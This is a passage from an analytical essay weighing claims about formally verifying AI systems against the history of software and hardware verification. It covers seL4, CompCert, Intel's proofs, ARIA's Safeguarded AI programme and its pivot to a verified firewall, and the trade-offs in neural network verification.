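A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that the actual proposals were narrower. A machine could come with a proof that it will not synthesise certain known pathogens, which doesn't require simulating a body. For example, the specification might forbid any sequence that matches a listed virus over 50 or more consecutive letters. Engineers could state and prove that today. But the machine would still make a dangerous virus that wasn't on the list, or print a listed one in 49-letter fragments for someone to join later.

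Both sides are therefore right about different specifications. People can specify narrow prohibitions, and a proof that a machine obeys them is useful, but nobody can write a specification for "causes no harm". Predictions that real specifications would be unmanageable partly held, and they are among the few strong claims in the record that still describe most software. Smith's warning that a proven program may rest on a wrong model of the world has held completely. Dickson's objections about harm and physical models are of these two kinds, so they deserve more weight than the arguments from hardness or undecidability.

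Dickson also makes a weaker argument. He writes that proofs that drones cannot crash would be so valuable that several would already exist if they were remotely practical. The 1979 critics reasoned the same way about cheque-printing programs, which led them to misjudge later tools. Dickson is less exposed to this error because he limits most of his claims to the near term.

He also asks how anyone would know that a proof describes the machine they are using. A buyer would have to inspect the circuits, and someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect anything. Gutmann's objection about machine code was similar. Researchers later answered it for seL4, but they still had to assume that the processor worked as described. Users of a model on a distant server would need both a proof about the program and evidence that the server is running that program.

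### Old and new claims side by side

| Present claim | Nearest past claim | How the past claim fared | What carries over to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking is intractable in the worst case (Young) | State explosion will defeat model checking | The theorem holds, but tools check many real designs | Progress on small networks; large ones are an open question |
| No algorithm can certify every general AI (Gumbau Mezquita) | The halting problem rules out correctness proofs | Failed | People may prove a system that they design for proof |
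| No non-trivial property of a very complex system can be proved (quoted by Yampolskiy) | Nobody can verify a real system | Failed | Strongest for the software around the model |
| Nobody can specify harm (Dickson) | Real specifications will be huge and unstable | Partly held | Narrow prohibitions are possible |
| No model of the physical world is good enough (Dickson) | A proven program may not do what users intend | Held | Applies fully to promises about outcomes |
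| Such proofs would exist by now if they were practical (Dickson) | No one has verified a real cheque-printing program | A poor guide to later tools | Better evidence about the next few years than about the distant future |
| Nobody can match a proof to the deployed machine (Dickson) | Proofs down to machine code are unlikely to be practical | Failed for code; hardware remains an assumption | Remote users need further evidence |

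### A change of course at ARIA

The largest test of the optimists' plan has moved towards conventional software. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, published the first plan for its Safeguarded AI programme in early 2024. ARIA wanted to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions.

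In November 2025 the agency cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI to produce these guarantees. David Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. He wanted to build tools for them instead, and his leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air-traffic control.

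In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's second plan, Ammann (2026) confirmed that £18 million had moved from machine learning to tools. She judged that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, and made cybersecurity the first priority. She acknowledged that proof effort "has historically scaled poorly with system size" but expected AI to change this.

One reason for this change was that AI had become better at formal work than the programme had planned for, and the other was political. Neither document reports a failed attempt to verify an AI system, so the change does not look like a surrender to the critics. Many verification researchers of the 1980s also turned from grand aims to achievable ones, but for different reasons. The change does suggest that people who believe in the method, and have money to spend on it, expect the quickest results from ordinary software.

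They have some evidence for this, though only for conventional code. In HACMS, an earlier programme at the American defence research agency DARPA, teams put seL4 and other verified components into real vehicles, including a helicopter that carries a crew. According to Ammann, the components held up under sustained attack by people hired to break in. This result is more convincing than a report from the builders because, as in the Csmith tests of CompCert, the aim was to find failures.

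The plan is also closer to the critics' view on specifications. Ammann expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. One of the programme's open challenges, she writes, is showing that a proof belongs to a particular system, a problem Dickson also listed among the limitations he described.

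### Where the comparison with chips and kernels breaks down

Intel's verifiers had an international standard that defined the right answer to every division. The seL4 team wrote a specification and then designed the kernel so that they could prove it met the specification. But developers train a language model because they cannot write down rules for good conversation, and the trained model is not divided into parts with separate jobs. Leroy could prove CompCert correct one pass at a time because he knew what each pass was for, whereas nobody can state what each layer of a language model is supposed to do.

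Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe one such network, which sorts small pictures into ten classes. It classified about 83.5 percent of the test pictures correctly, and for 66 percent a verifier could also prove that changing every colour value by up to 2 steps out of 255 would not alter its correct answer. When changes of up to 8 steps were allowed, a similar network classified 57.2 percent correctly, and the verifier could prove this stability for 35.5 percent. Ordinary networks get more than 95 percent of these pictures right. By contrast, the verified seL4 kernel took only about a tenth longer to send a message than a comparable unverified kernel.

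Neural networks are easier to verify than kernels in one respect. Their verifiers run without human help, so a developer can rerun the checks after retraining a network. The seL4 team, by contrast, needed a person-year to repair its proofs after one small but awkward change. Networks keep this advantage only while the properties are simple enough for an automatic tool to check.

The record is a biased sample. People remember seL4, CompCert and the Core i7 because they worked. The UCLA team that had finished a fifth of its code proofs by about 1980 is much less famous, and many other projects must have ended without a paper. If 50 teams tried to verify systems and three succeeded, a history covering only those three would make success look normal. The sample of predictions is biased too, because bold predictions that failed make better stories than cautious ones that held.

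The graded claims are too few and too closely connected for their failure rate to tell us how likely today's pessimists are to be wrong. The reasons particular arguments failed are a better guide, but only where the same reasons apply to AI. The mistake about the halting problem plainly does apply. The lesson that engineers can design a system so that it can be verified applies much better to the software around a model than to the model itself.

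### How long "eventually" took

Several pessimistic claims failed only after long delays, and the length matters if AI is advancing quickly.

| Start | Later success | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Clarke and Emerson propose model checking, 1981 | A model checker finds errors in an IEEE standard, 1992 | 11 years |
| Clarke and Emerson propose model checking, 1981 | Chip companies use model checkers, mid-1990s | About 14 years |
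| Pentium division error, 1994 | Intel relies on proofs for the Core i7 cluster, late 2000s | About 14 years |
| Gutmann doubts proofs about machine code, 2000 | Researchers link seL4's proof to its machine code, 2013 | 13 years |
| The 1979 critique | seL4's first complete proof, 2009 | 30 years |

The date for industrial use comes from Communications of the ACM, which adds that standard languages for writing the properties arrived only in the early 2000s. All these figures depend on the starting point; seL4 took 40 years if we count from Hoare's 1969 paper.

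Someone who predicted in 1979 that verified kernels would come eventually was right, but the prediction didn't help anyone buying a computer in 1995. Likewise, if dangerous AI systems arrive within five years and methods for verifying them take 15, the optimists can be right about feasibility and the methods still come too late. Dickson expects this to happen. He thinks AI will help decisively with the hard parts, such as modelling the world, only once it is far more capable than human experts, if it helps at all.

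Neural networks also keep changing. The seL4 team could spend years on one kernel because the kernel stayed much the same. In the nine years after Katz's proof, verifiers went from networks of 300 neurons to an image classifier with 138 million parameters. That is a large advance, but the classifier's design was published in 2014. By the time verifiers could handle it, developers had moved on to language models that were much larger and worked differently.

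AI may shorten the delays as well as the time available. Stanley Bak and a colleague at Stony Brook University used the AI tool Claude Code to write a new network verifier, Vibecheck, in two months. According to Ladner and colleagues, it came second among thirteen tools and gave no incorrect answers in the main track. Bak's earlier verifier, nnenum, came eleventh. Bak was already an expert, so this doesn't show what a beginner could do, but it is good evidence that verifiers no longer have to take years to build.

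By an untested estimate, AI made the proof in the Move project four or five times faster. A 30-year delay would shrink to six or seven years if every part of it sped up that much, but there is no reason to expect that. The delays in the table included waiting for faster computers, better theory and customers who cared. Intel already had proof methods when the Pentium failed, but it took them seriously only after that mistake cost it $475 million. Writing proofs faster also doesn't help anyone measure a human body or decide what counts as misinformation.

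The long delays are least relevant to the conventional software that contains an AI system. Methods for verifying a kernel, a compiler or a cryptographic library have existed since 2009 or soon after, so applying them to a firewall doesn't require a breakthrough. The remaining obstacles are the cost, which AI seems to be lowering, and whether companies will pay it. ARIA's programme ends in late 2027, which leaves it little more than a year to show that a verified firewall can protect a real power grid or water system.
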